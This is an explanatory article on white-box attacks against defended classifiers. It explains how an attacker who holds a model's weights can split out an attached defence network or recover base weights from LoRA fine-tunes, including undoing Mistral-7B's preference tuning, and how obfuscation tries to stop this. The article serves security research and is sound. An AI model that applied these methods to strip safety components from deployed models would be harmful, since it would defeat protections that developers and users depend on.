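# Defending a classifier against white-box extraction by obfuscation or distillation, and the limits of both

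## What is an assembled classifier, and why would anyone want to take it apart?

An assembled classifier is one that developers build by joining separately trained neural networks, for instance by adding their outputs. Developers sometimes do this for security. Without retraining an accurate image classifier, they can attach a second network that makes attacks easy to detect. But anyone who holds the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, may be able to detach the second network and attack the bare classifier. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, built a defence of this kind and pointed out this weakness. They proposed to fix it by obfuscation, which makes a model's construction hard to read, or by distillation, which trains a new network to reproduce the old one's outputs.

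### Scores, gradients and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each class. These class scores are also called soft labels, and the class with the highest score is the classifier's prediction. Zhang and colleagues worked with two standard collections of small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles of 32 by 32 pixels. Both have ten classes and 10,000 test images.

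An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes making such inputs as evasion, an attack on a trained model, unlike poisoning, which interferes with training. The attacker chooses the wrong label in advance in a targeted attack and accepts any wrong label in an untargeted one.

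Random changes rarely work, since a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values. Gradients shorten the search. The gradient of a score with respect to the image is a list with one entry for each of those values, and each entry gives the rate at which the score would change if that value went up a little. An attacker who has the list can shift every value in the harmful direction at once. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in a single step:

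$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y_{true})\big)$$

Here J is the loss, which measures how far the output of a network with weights θ is from the right answer on image x, and ε sets the size of the change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point near the image and takes many smaller steps of the same kind. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, treating the boundary as flat. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, FGSM succeeded on 88.7% of images, and PGD and DeepFool on all of them.

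### What the adversary holds

An adversary with white-box access has the weights and the architecture, can run the model on any input, and can read every internal value. They can therefore compute exact gradients with one backward pass through the network. An adversary with black-box access can only submit inputs and look at outputs. This makes attacks harder but still possible, since some attacks estimate gradients from the scores and others search using only the final labels.

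Definitions of white-box access differ on whether the adversary knows the training data. NIST's definition includes this knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary lacks the original training set, because anyone who had it could train a new classifier and would not need to take the old one apart.

Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware normally has white-box access to it. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) judge attacks on the shipped model file to be more practical than attacks that need control over another user's inputs, because the attacker can install the app and study it at leisure. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 403 Android apps from Google Play and found 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones. Most of the apps held several models, and in some apps the models worked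 together on one task.

One obstacle for an attacker is that phone formats let a model run forwards but not backwards, so gradients can't be computed directly from the file. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes tools that remove this obstacle, including REOM, which converts such files back into a form that supports gradient computation.

### What the adversary wants

A person with access to a model may want all of its weights, a copy of its behaviour, or just one of its parts. The literature has precise names for the first two goals. *SNIFF* (2020), a paper on recovering networks by inducing hardware faults, describes exact extraction as obtaining a network with the same architecture and weights. For many kinds of network, nobody can do this from queries alone, but someone who already has an unprotected model file can do it by copying the file.

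Copying behaviour is a looser goal, and it can be defined more or less strictly. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) defines functionally equivalent extraction as building a model Ô that agrees with the original O on every possible input, Ô(x) = O(x). Fidelity extraction requires agreement only on the inputs that matter in practice, including those the original gets wrong. Task-accuracy extraction requires a model that is right as often as the original, even if the two err on different images. Which of these an adversary needs depends on the purpose. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020) links accuracy to theft and fidelity to reconnaissance, where the copy (the surrogate) is a first step towards something else, such as finding adversarial examples. Even a device owner may well prefer a good surrogate to the exact weights. *Understanding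 the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a device owner who records everything the untrusted processor handles and is content with a model that performs about as well as the original.

Separation means recovering one part of an assembled model in usable form. It needs its own name because "extraction" usually refers to copying. For example, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a model extraction attack in its glossary as an attempt to replicate a target's functionality. Zhang and colleagues, however, use "extract" to mean pulling a classifier out of a larger model.

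The difference matters most when one part is a defence. If an adversary obtains a perfect functional copy of a defended classifier, the copy misleads a gradient attack exactly as the original does, because two functions that agree everywhere have the same gradients. Having the complete weights does not help either, as long as the adversary runs the attack on the complete model. The adversary needs the classifier without its defence, or a surrogate that is too inexact a copy to reproduce the defence.

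### The attractor defence, step by step

Zhang and colleagues begin with a trained classifier C, which returns n scores for n classes. Next to it they place a watermark decoder W. A digital watermark is a faint pattern that someone hides in an image to carry a message, and a decoder measures how strongly an image matches each of the possible messages. W knows n messages and therefore also returns n numbers. The assembled model M adds the two lists and rescales the result:

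$$M(x) = \frac{C(x) + W(x)}{|C(x) + W(x)|}$$

The division rescales the scores without changing their order. The addition ties class i to message i, so anyone who follows the gradient of M to raise the combined score for "cat" also strengthens the watermark that shares a slot with "cat". Lowering the score weakens that watermark.

The purpose of W is to fill the space of images with attractors. An attractor is a point towards which the gradients around it lead. Formally, let L be the attack objective function, the quantity that an attack tries to raise or lower, and let y_t stand for class t. A point x₀ is a μ-attractor if it has a surrounding region, its basin, in which every x satisfies

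$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_t),\; x_0 - x\big) \ge 1 - \mu$$

The cosine measures how closely the direction of the gradient at x matches that of the straight line from x to x₀. It equals 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. With μ = 0.2, the gradient may deviate from the line to the attractor by at most about 37 degrees. This is a strict condition in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because two directions picked at random there are almost always close to perpendicular.

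Watermark decoders supply many such points. A usable watermarking scheme must hide any message in any image without visible damage, so for each message, every image has a watermarked version close to it. For the plainly joined model, Zhang and colleagues used a scheme called quantization index modulation. Each message is a string of bits, one per pixel. For a chosen step size δ, the values 0.5δ, 2.5δ, 4.5δ and so on encode a 0, and the values 1.5δ, 3.5δ and so on encode a 1. The decoder measures how far each pixel is from the nearest value that encodes the right bit, takes a weighted sum of these distances, and gives a high score when the sum is small. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, they mixed a step size of 3 with one of 128. They included the coarse step to counter attacks that average gradients over several iterations or many images, since averaging smooths away fine detail.

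### Why one part controls the label and the other controls the gradient

The defence depends on an imbalance between the two parts. Zhang and colleagues fed the 10,000 MNIST test images to C and W and compared the sizes of their outputs and gradients, measured as sums of absolute values. C had much larger outputs than W but much smaller gradients.

This is possible because a function's height doesn't determine its steepness. For a single pixel and a step size of 3, the values that encode a given bit lie six brightness levels apart. As the pixel brightens, its distance to the nearest of these values rises and falls once every six levels and never exceeds 3. The distance therefore stays small but has a slope almost everywhere. C's scores, by contrast, differ greatly between a clear image of the digit 3 and a clear image of an 8, but the change is spread over a long distance, and the scores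 hardly change near an image that C labels with confidence.

So C's large scores decide an ordinary image's label, and the small changes W makes to those scores determine which way an attacker moves the image. On MNIST, the gradient of the joined model typically had a cosine above 0.8 with the direction to the nearest attractor, while the gradient of C alone showed no such alignment. The attractors have a weaker effect on attacks that use only labels. For those attacks, Zhang and colleagues used the share of nearby points that receive a given label as the objective. They found that slightly more than half of the images lay in a basin when μ was set to 0.9, which accepts a cosine as low as 0.1.

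The detector uses the tie between classes and messages. It runs W separately on the incoming image and raises an alarm if W's highest score exceeds a threshold U, its lowest falls below a threshold L, or the standard deviation of its scores exceeds a threshold σ₀. An unusually high score suggests a targeted attack, which has strengthened one watermark, while an unusually low one suggests an untargeted attack, which has weakened the watermark of the true class. A wide spread suggests that somebody has been optimising the sum.

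Another component, the recovery analyser, then estimates the original label. After an untargeted attack, it picks the class with the lowest W score. After a targeted attack, it picks the class with the highest C score, on the grounds that the attack mostly changed the W scores and barely changed the C scores.

### How the plainly joined model performed

The defence barely lowers accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell from 99.3% for C alone to 98.9% for the joined model on MNIST, and from 90.1% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10. With the detector and the recovery analyser on and false alarms held to 0.5%, the figures were 98.6% and 89.6%. The usual alternative, adversarial training, trains a classifier on adversarial examples and lowers clean accuracy much more. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the ten most robust models in each of its categories score 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points lower on clean images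 than the median ordinary model. This comparison makes the attractors look better than they should, though, because adversarially trained models stay robust when the attacker has the weights.

Zhang and colleagues ran 18 known attacks, ten untargeted and eight targeted. They counted an attack as an overall success only if it changed the label and escaped the detector, which they had set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean images. Some of the CIFAR-10 results:

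| Attack | Success on C alone | Success on joined model | Of those, detected | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 88.7% | 53.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 100.0% | 94.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepFool | 100.0% | 99.5% | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner (targeted) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Momentum FGSM (targeted) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| OptMargin | 100.0% | 100.0% | 81.9% | 18.1% |

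The paper's headline result is that DeepFool evaded detection 1.9% of the time. Three earlier detectors missed it between 78.5% and 98.5% of the time, though those numbers come from DEEPSEC, a benchmark whose results other researchers had disputed, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. OptMargin, an attack that looks for adversarial examples that survive small further changes, evaded detection most often. Tightening the limit on false alarms to 0.5% hardly changed either result, with DeepFool's rate rising to 2.0% and OptMargin's to 18.9%.

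The table also shows that nearly all of the protection on CIFAR-10 came from the detector, which detected the traces that the attack left in W's scores. The attractors seldom prevented the stronger attacks from changing the label, and DeepFool still changed it on 99.5% of images. On MNIST, however, PGD's raw success fell from 100% to 6.9%, so the attractors interfered with the search itself.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the joined model under harder conditions. These attacks exposed weak spots in the defence, but none came close to breaking it. When the attacks could use the label that the recovery analyser returned, success rates on CIFAR-10 rose to 3.3% for DeepFool, 22.7% for OptMargin and 28.1% for an attack that applies one fixed pattern to every image. Sign-OPT, which ignores the scores and works from final labels, succeeded 5.3% of the time. A version of PGD that smoothed its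 gradients over successive steps and neighbouring points succeeded 24.3% of the time.

### The assumption behind these numbers

In all of these runs, the attacker treated M as a single ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues call this setting "white-box access without exploiting stitching", where "stitching" is their word for the join. The attacker can compute exact gradients through M, but does not know that M is a sum and does not look for the pieces. They justify the setting as a bound on black-box attacks, because an attacker with exact gradients should do at least as well as one who has to estimate them. The results are therefore fair evidence about an attacker who can only send queries.

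These results are not evidence about an attacker who opens the file. Zhang and colleagues concede that giving out the joined model in white-box form makes no sense in practice, because the adversary can extract the original classifier and break the mechanism.

The imbalance that makes the defence work also makes this attack damaging. If the attacker has C and computes gradients from it alone, those gradients do not point to any attractor. Following them therefore doesn't shift W's scores systematically, and the detector has little to find. The attacker then submits the altered image to M. Because C supplies most of M's score, an image that fools C will usually fool M too, though it may need a slightly larger change to outweigh W's contribution. Zhang and colleagues expect the outcome to resemble an attack on the undefended network, where DeepFool succeeded on every image.

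Other products also combine separately trained parts. An image generator may come with a second network that screens its pictures, and a public base model may come with a small proprietary adapter. TEESlice, a design in the phone survey by Huang and colleagues, similarly combines a public backbone with private slices. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) puts the attractor construction to a second use, giving each buyer a copy with different attractors so that adversarial examples from one copy fail on another.

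### What obfuscation and distillation are for

Model obfuscation rewrites a model so that it computes the same function, or nearly the same, but its construction is hard to read. For models on phones, Huang and colleagues describe the aim as concealing structure, parameters and the order of execution, so that an attacker has trouble finding, inspecting and reusing the model. In the attractor defence, obfuscation is meant to stop the attacker from telling which weights in M belong to C and which to W, even though C's computation may still be somewhere inside M. Zhang and colleagues tested one form of this, a single network trained to do both jobs.

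The similar phrase "gradient obfuscation" refers to a different kind of defence, one that breaks or hides the gradients so that an attacker cannot follow them. The attractor defence instead needs smooth, informative gradients to lead an attacker to an attractor, so an obfuscated version of M has to preserve them.

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, which here would be the whole assembled model M. The student learns the sum C(x) + W(x) as one function and never receives the two terms separately, so its weights should contain no block that an attacker could cut out and use as C. Obfuscation, by contrast, keeps such a block but is supposed to stop the attacker from finding it. The student has to reproduce W's fine ripple as well as C's labels, since a student that learned only the labels would be an undefended classifier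 again.

The older technique of defensive distillation used distillation for a different purpose, to make an ordinary classifier harder to fool, and had no second network to hide. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security value of certified robustness, cites it as one in a long series of defences that attackers later defeated.

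## How does someone who holds the weights separate the parts?

The difficulty depends on how the developer joined the parts. If they are still two branches that meet at an addition, separating them takes a small edit to the model file. If the developer has merged the branches layer by layer, the attacker has to find groups of units with no connections between the groups. If the parts share the same weights, a single model does not contain enough information to split them, so the attacker also needs, for example, other models built on the same base.

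### Cutting the graph at the addition

A model file describes a network as a computation graph, which lists the operations and which outputs feed which inputs. In the plainly joined model, the classifier C and the watermark decoder W both take the image as input, and a single addition combines their outputs. The attacker traces the graph back from that addition, makes one branch's output the output of the whole model, and deletes the other branch. The attacker can tell which branch is the classifier by testing them on a few labelled images.

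Sometimes the adversary does not even need the cut. The detector runs W by itself, so a device that carries the detector also carries a working copy of W. The adversary can read the sum before M rescales it, and subtract:

$$C(x) = \big(C(x) + W(x)\big) - W(x)$$

The adversary can subtract the gradients in the same way. This works however the developer has rearranged the inside of M, because it uses only the sum. Hiding the join therefore protects C only if the adversary can't obtain the detector, for instance because it is kept on a server. The threat model of Zhang and colleagues ranges from no access to the detector to full white-box access.

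### Merging the branches into one chain

A developer can remove the telltale addition by merging the two networks. Each unit in a network multiplies its incoming values by its weights, sums them, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The most common choice is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose C and W each have two hidden layers, meaning layers between the input and the output. Leaving out the biases, the merged network computes

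$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\begin{bmatrix} A_C \\ A_W \end{bmatrix} x\right), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\begin{bmatrix} H_C & 0 \\ 0 & H_W \end{bmatrix} h_1\right), \quad C(x) + W(x) = \begin{bmatrix} V_C & V_W \end{bmatrix} h_2$$

where A, H and V are the weight matrices of the successive layers. The last multiplication performs the addition, so the graph is now a single chain with no branch to cut. If one part has fewer layers, the developer can pad it with layers that copy their input, since ReLU leaves non-negative numbers alone.

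The zeros in the middle matrix still reveal the join between C and W, because they show that no unit of C feeds a unit of W. To disguise the zeros, the developer has to rewrite the weights without changing what the network computes.

### Which rewritings leave the function unchanged

The simplest rewriting reorders the units of a hidden layer, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. A second multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divides its outgoing weights by c, which leaves the output unchanged because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes these as the two main groups of function-preserving changes in fully connected ReLU networks. A layer of d units has d! orderings and d free scaling factors (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026),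 so a layer of just 20 units has more than two quintillion orderings. But an attacker who wants one part does not have to find the original order, because neither reordering nor rescaling turns a zero weight into a non-zero one.

The developer can also add units that contribute nothing. Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, used such "dummy neurons" to defeat ownership watermarks, secret messages that a company hides in a model's weights to prove theft later. (These have nothing to do with the decoder W.) They built dummy neurons in three ways:

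- An inert unit has only zeros as its incoming weights, or only zeros as its outgoing weights.
- A cancelling group consists of two or more units with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights that add up to zero.
- A split replaces one real unit with several copies that share its incoming weights and whose outgoing weights add up to the original ones.

Yan and colleagues then shuffled and rescaled the layer to hide the additions. In their test on a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy was 91.55% before and after.

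ReLU rules out a general mix of units, which would hide the blocks much better because it could replace every unit with a blend of units from C and W. Suppose a layer has two units whose values before ReLU are z₁ and z₂, and the developer replaces them with their sum and their difference. Before the mix, ReLU turned both z = (1, −1) and z = (1, 0) into (1, 0). After the mix, they become (0, 2) and (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The next layer would have to map both vectors to whatever it used to compute from (1, 0) while still handling every other input correctly, and no matrix can do that.

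Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved that the only invertible matrices that can pass through a ReLU layer are combinations of reordering and positive rescaling. A matrix passes through if applying it before the layer has the same effect as applying some matrix after it. They also transformed the weights at one layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, froze everything up to that point, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes over the training data) to adapt. The network lost much less accuracy when the transformation was a random reordering and rescaling than when it was a random rotation.

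The developer has even less freedom in networks with skip connections, which add the values of an earlier layer to those of a later one. Godfrey and colleagues note that all the layers joined this way must receive the same transformation.

Where two layers follow each other with no nonlinear function between them, however, any invertible mix is possible. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the identity as

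$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 g^{-1})(g W_1) x$$

for any invertible matrix g. The query and key weights of attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another, have the same freedom. A developer could use a dense g to fill in every zero in both matrices. But the attacker can simply multiply the two matrices together. The g cancels, and if no weight connected C to W before the mix, the product is again two blocks with zeros elsewhere.

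### A worked example

Take two small ReLU networks, each with two hidden layers of two units, and place them side by side. In the matrix between the hidden layers, each column belongs to a unit in the first layer and each row to a unit in the second:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 & -3 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 5 \end{bmatrix}$$

The upper left block belongs to C and the lower right block to W. The developer now shuffles both layers. In the new order, C owns the second and third columns and the first and fourth rows. The developer also rescales the first-layer units by 2, 1/2, 1/5 and 1, which divides the columns by those numbers, and the second-layer units by 2, 3, 4 and 1, which multiplies the rows. The attacker finds this matrix in the file:

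$$H = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 8 & 10 & 0 \\ 6 & 0 & 0 & -9 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 & 20 \\ 0 & -2 & 15 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Call the first-layer units a₁ to a₄ and the second-layer units b₁ to b₄. The attacker starts at b₁, whose row has non-zero entries in columns 2 and 3, so b₁ belongs with a₂ and a₃. Columns 2 and 3 also have non-zero entries in row 4, which adds b₄. Row 4 leads back to a₂ and a₃ and to nothing else, so the group is complete. The remaining units, a₁, a₄, b₂ and b₃, form the other group. The two recovered blocks are

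$$\begin{bmatrix} 8 & 10 \\ -2 & 15 \end{bmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{bmatrix} 6 & -9 \\ 2 & 20 \end{bmatrix}$$

These numbers differ from the originals, but the layers before and after contain factors that cancel the differences. If the attacker also takes the incoming weights and biases of a₂ and a₃ and the outgoing weights of b₁ and b₄, the result computes the same function as C, apart from one constant per class, because the merged output layer stores only the sum of the two parts' final biases. These constants don't affect the gradients of the scores, and the attacker can adjust them using a few labelled images.

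The same search works on large networks, because the attacker only has to visit each non-zero weight once. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, each entry of the matrix is a small filter, and two units are unconnected only if every weight in the filter between them is zero. The search needs at least two hidden layers. With only one, every hidden unit connects only to the inputs and outputs, which both parts share, so the attacker can't tell from any matrix where one part ends.

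### Dummy weights and dummy units

The developer might replace the zeros with small dummy weights. This changes the function slightly, since some of W's values now leak into C and vice versa. With dummies between 0.1 and 0.4 in size, the matrix could look like this:

$$H' = \begin{bmatrix} 0.3 & 8 & 10 & -0.2 \\ 6 & 0.1 & -0.4 & -9 \\ 2 & -0.3 & 0.2 & 20 \\ 0.1 & -2 & 15 & 0.4 \end{bmatrix}$$

Every unit now connects to every other, so following non-zero entries returns a single group. But the smallest real weight is five times the largest dummy, so the attacker can recover the original pattern by setting every weight below 1 to zero. This removes the leaks along with the dummies.

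Rescaling makes thresholds less reliable. If the developer multiplies the second row by 100, its dummies become 10 and 40, larger than most of the real weights elsewhere. The attacker can undo this by balancing the matrix. They divide each row by the sum of its absolute values, then do the same for each column, and repeat until all the sums settle at 1. For a square matrix without zeros, this always converges, and the result, ignoring signs, doesn't depend on the developer's scaling factors.

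Spectral clustering needs no threshold because it weighs all of a unit's connections together. The attacker treats the size of each weight as the strength of a link and looks for the split into two groups with the weakest links between them. One way to find it is to take the absolute value of every entry, divide each by the square root of the product of its row and column sums, and compute the singular values of the result. If two groups have no links between them, the two largest singular values are both exactly 1. For H′, the four values are about 1, 0.95, 0.36 and 0.35. The second is close to 1 and the third is far below it, which indicates two nearly separate groups. The singular vectors for the second value have one sign for a₂, a₃, b₁ and b₄ and the opposite sign for the rest, which is the correct split.

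This can work even if a few dummy weights are larger than a few real ones, as long as most links between C and W are weak. The developer could defeat it by making all of those links strong, but strong links also pass large unwanted signals between C and W. The network would then stop working unless the developer cancelled those signals or retrained it.

Yan and colleagues' cancelling groups provide that cancellation. Suppose the developer adds two first-layer units with identical incoming weights and gives them large, exactly opposite outgoing weights to each of the second-layer units b₁ to b₄. Their contributions cancel, so the output stays the same, but b₁ to b₄ now share neighbours, and the search for separate groups fails.

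The attacker has to remove such units first, and Yan and colleagues give an algorithm for this. It rescales every unit's incoming weights to a standard length and merges units whose incoming weights then match. It adds up the merged units' outgoing weights, each multiplied by its unit's original length, and deletes any unit whose outgoing weights come to zero. In the example, the two added units merge, their outgoing weights sum to zero, and the blocks reappear. The algorithm has to start at the first hidden layer, because in later layers the random weights from earlier dummies make matching units look different.

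For Yan and colleagues, this was a partial defence at best. Their algorithm removed the dummy neurons but couldn't recover the original scale of the weights, so all nine ownership watermarks they tested stayed unreadable. Someone separating C from W doesn't need the original scale, because a rescaled copy of C computes the same scores. Dummy units that match only approximately would be a more serious obstacle, because the algorithm's exact comparison would miss them.

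### When the parts share the same weights

Everything so far relies on each part having its own units. Some assembled models instead add one part's weights to the other's. The standard example is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to adjust a large pretrained model to a new task. The developer freezes a weight matrix W_P of the base model and trains a correction BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The number r is the rank of the correction and is usually small compared with the size of W_P. Afterwards, the developer can merge the two:

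$$W' = W_P + BA$$

W′ has the same shape as W_P and contains no zeros that would show where the parts were joined. Someone who has W_P can subtract it from W′ to get the correction, but without W_P, infinitely many pairs of base and correction could add up to the same W′.

An attacker can separate the parts by comparing several merged models with the same base. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) assumes an attacker who has n such models but neither the base nor the separate corrections, M₁ to Mₙ. Subtracting one merged model from another removes the base and leaves M₁ − M₂, a matrix of rank at most 2r. This difference doesn't determine M₁ and M₂, because it can be split into two matrices of rank r in infinitely many ways. A third model narrows the choice, because M₁ must then fit both M₁ − M₂ and M₁ − M₃.

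Their algorithm, Spectral DeTuning, looks for one shared matrix W and n low-rank corrections that together come as close as possible to the merged models:

$$\min_{W, M_1, \ldots, M_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W'_i - (W + M_i) \rVert^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \mathrm{rank}\, M_i \le r$$

The method first estimates W as the average of the merged matrices. It subtracts this estimate from each merged matrix and keeps only the r strongest directions of the difference as the estimate of that model's correction. It then subtracts each estimated correction from its merged matrix and averages the results to get a better estimate of W. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing. Each step has an exact solution, so the method needs no gradients, training data or runs of the model. Starting with a lower rank and raising it gradually made the method faster and more accurate.

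The attacker doesn't need to know r in advance. The difference between any two merged models gives a lower limit on the sum of their two ranks. Horwitz and colleagues tried hundreds of combinations, and in every one the smallest ranks that satisfied all these limits were correct. The same check reveals a model with a different base, because its difference from the others has full rank. They used it to identify a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, among fine-tunes of version 1.5.

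They tested the attack on an image classifier (a Vision Transformer, or ViT), on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with corrections from a public marketplace, and on Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. The errors below are averages of the base-ten logarithm of the squared error per weight, so −16 means a typical squared error of 10⁻¹⁶.

| Base model | Merged models used | Error when averaging them | Error of Spectral DeTuning |
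|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction tuning | 12 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preference tuning | 8 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a standard measure of visual difference, the recovered Stable Diffusion model's pictures differed from the original's by 0.009, compared with 0.482 for plain averaging. Developers use preference tuning to help make language models safer, and recovering the weights from before that step undid its effect. The attack on Mistral took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

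This is strong evidence that merging a low-rank part into a base does not hide the base when the developer releases several variants, which the attack requires. It is weaker evidence about other ways of combining the parts. Horwitz and colleagues left ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, as a harder open problem. They knew of no defence against the attack, but suggested changing the training so that an attacker would need an impractically large number of variants.

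The attractor defence raises a related concern when a seller gives each buyer a copy with different attractors, because buyers who pool their copies then hold several models that contain the same classifier. Spectral DeTuning would apply directly only if the copies differed by low-rank changes to shared weights.

### Splitting a single network into components

An attacker with only one model, whose parts share weights, needs a rule for choosing among the possible splits. Researchers who try to explain how neural networks work face a similar problem, and since 2025 some have developed methods called parameter decomposition. These methods express a network's weights as a sum of components, assuming that the network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input.

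The first of them was attribution-based parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They trained the components to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input and each one simple, which in practice means low rank and few layers. For each input, the method estimates how much every component matters, keeps the top k, and trains those to reproduce the network's output on their own. Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that computes 100 simple functions with 50 units. But each component is as large as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on k.

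*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced the computation the method needs by building each weight matrix from rank-one pieces. For every input, a small trained function predicts how much each piece can be shrunk without changing the output. The method then shrinks the pieces predicted to be unimportant by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. It recovered the known mechanisms more accurately than the earlier method, and in somewhat harder toy networks of up to three layers. In one network, the earlier method had split an output matrix into about 100 components, while the new one found a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a badly chosen k. An attacker working on a real model would have no known answer to check such a choice against.

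*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) extended the stochastic method to transformers, the architecture behind language models. Christensen and Smith fully decomposed a toy transformer, but on GPT-2 small, a real language model from 2019, they used only two sentences about athletes. Suppressing one or two of the pieces they found could make the model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on unrelated facts.

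Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) published the first decomposition of a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model except the tables that convert words to numbers and back. Besides removing pieces at random, they searched for the removals that would do the most damage. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model used an average of 205 at each position in a text.

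With all the pieces in place, the model predicted text almost as well as the original. Randomly weakening the pieces that the method had labelled unimportant lowered performance to the level the original had reached after 27% of its training. A longer search for harmful removals broke the model completely, so some of those labels were wrong.

Results on larger models are more limited. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, point out that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone don't show which is right. They narrowed the choice by tying each piece to a pattern in the model's internal values, and decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, the largest of which has eight billion parameters.

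To test whether the pieces were meaningful, Cao and colleagues showed a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For the Qwen matrix, it was right 57% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues scored 22% on the same matrix. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small together, into 442,368 pieces. Complete decompositions therefore exist for models of roughly a hundred million parameters, while decompositions of billion-parameter models cover single matrices.

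Even a complete decomposition would not immediately separate C from W. The methods tell mechanisms apart by finding inputs on which one is active and another is not, but in the attractor defence both parts contribute to the score of every image. The stochastic method had trouble with this in its toy networks. The pieces of the rank-50 block were active together on nearly every input, and their individual directions were arbitrary, so a piece could just as easily have mixed two parts as belonged to one.

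An attacker might have more success with pieces that respond only to certain images. They could remove these one at a time, assigning a piece to C if accuracy falls and to W if accuracy holds but the gradients stop leading to attractors. None of these papers tests this on a model with separately trained parts.

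## Can rewriting the model's structure or code hide the joins?

The attacks in the last section start from a readable list of operations and weights. A developer can try to hide that list by disguising the model file, or by compiling the model into machine code and disguising the code. The published tools work well against attackers who rely on ready-made software, but much less well against someone who runs the model and records its values, because the device still has to compute the right scores. An addition that joins two branches, like the one between C and W, is also one of the hardest steps to disguise.

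Attackers can examine a model in several ways, and each disguise works against only some of them:

- A file parser reads the stored model without running it.
- A side-channel observer never sees the file, but measures the timing or memory traffic of the hardware while the model runs.
- A decompiler takes a model in machine code and reconstructs its operations.
- Instrumentation runs the model with extra code inserted, which records values or changes steps along the way.

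Someone with white-box access can use all of these.

### Misleading an outside observer

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) defends against an attacker who can monitor the graphics processor running the model and wants to learn its architecture, meaning the order, types and sizes of its layers. The attacker first runs thousands of random networks on the same kind of processor and trains a predictor to turn each hardware trace into a list of layers. Predictors given readings of timing, memory and cache use made almost no mistakes on ordinary networks.

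NeurObfuscator distorts the trace with eight moves that leave the model's output unchanged:

| Move | What the developer does | What the observer misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Layer widening | Duplicates some output channels and adjusts the next layer to match | Layer size |
| Layer branching | Splits a layer into two or four smaller ones and recombines their outputs | Number of layers |
| Layer deepening | Inserts a layer that copies its input | Number of layers |
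| Layer skipping | Adds the output of an all-zero layer | Number of layers |
| Dummy addition | Adds a block of zeros to a layer's output | Layer size |
| Kernel widening | Pads the filters with zeros, for example from 3×3 to 5×5 | Layer size |
| Selective fusion | Runs small operations separately instead of merging them into the layer before | Number of operations |
| Schedule modification | Changes how the processor divides up a layer's work | Layer size |

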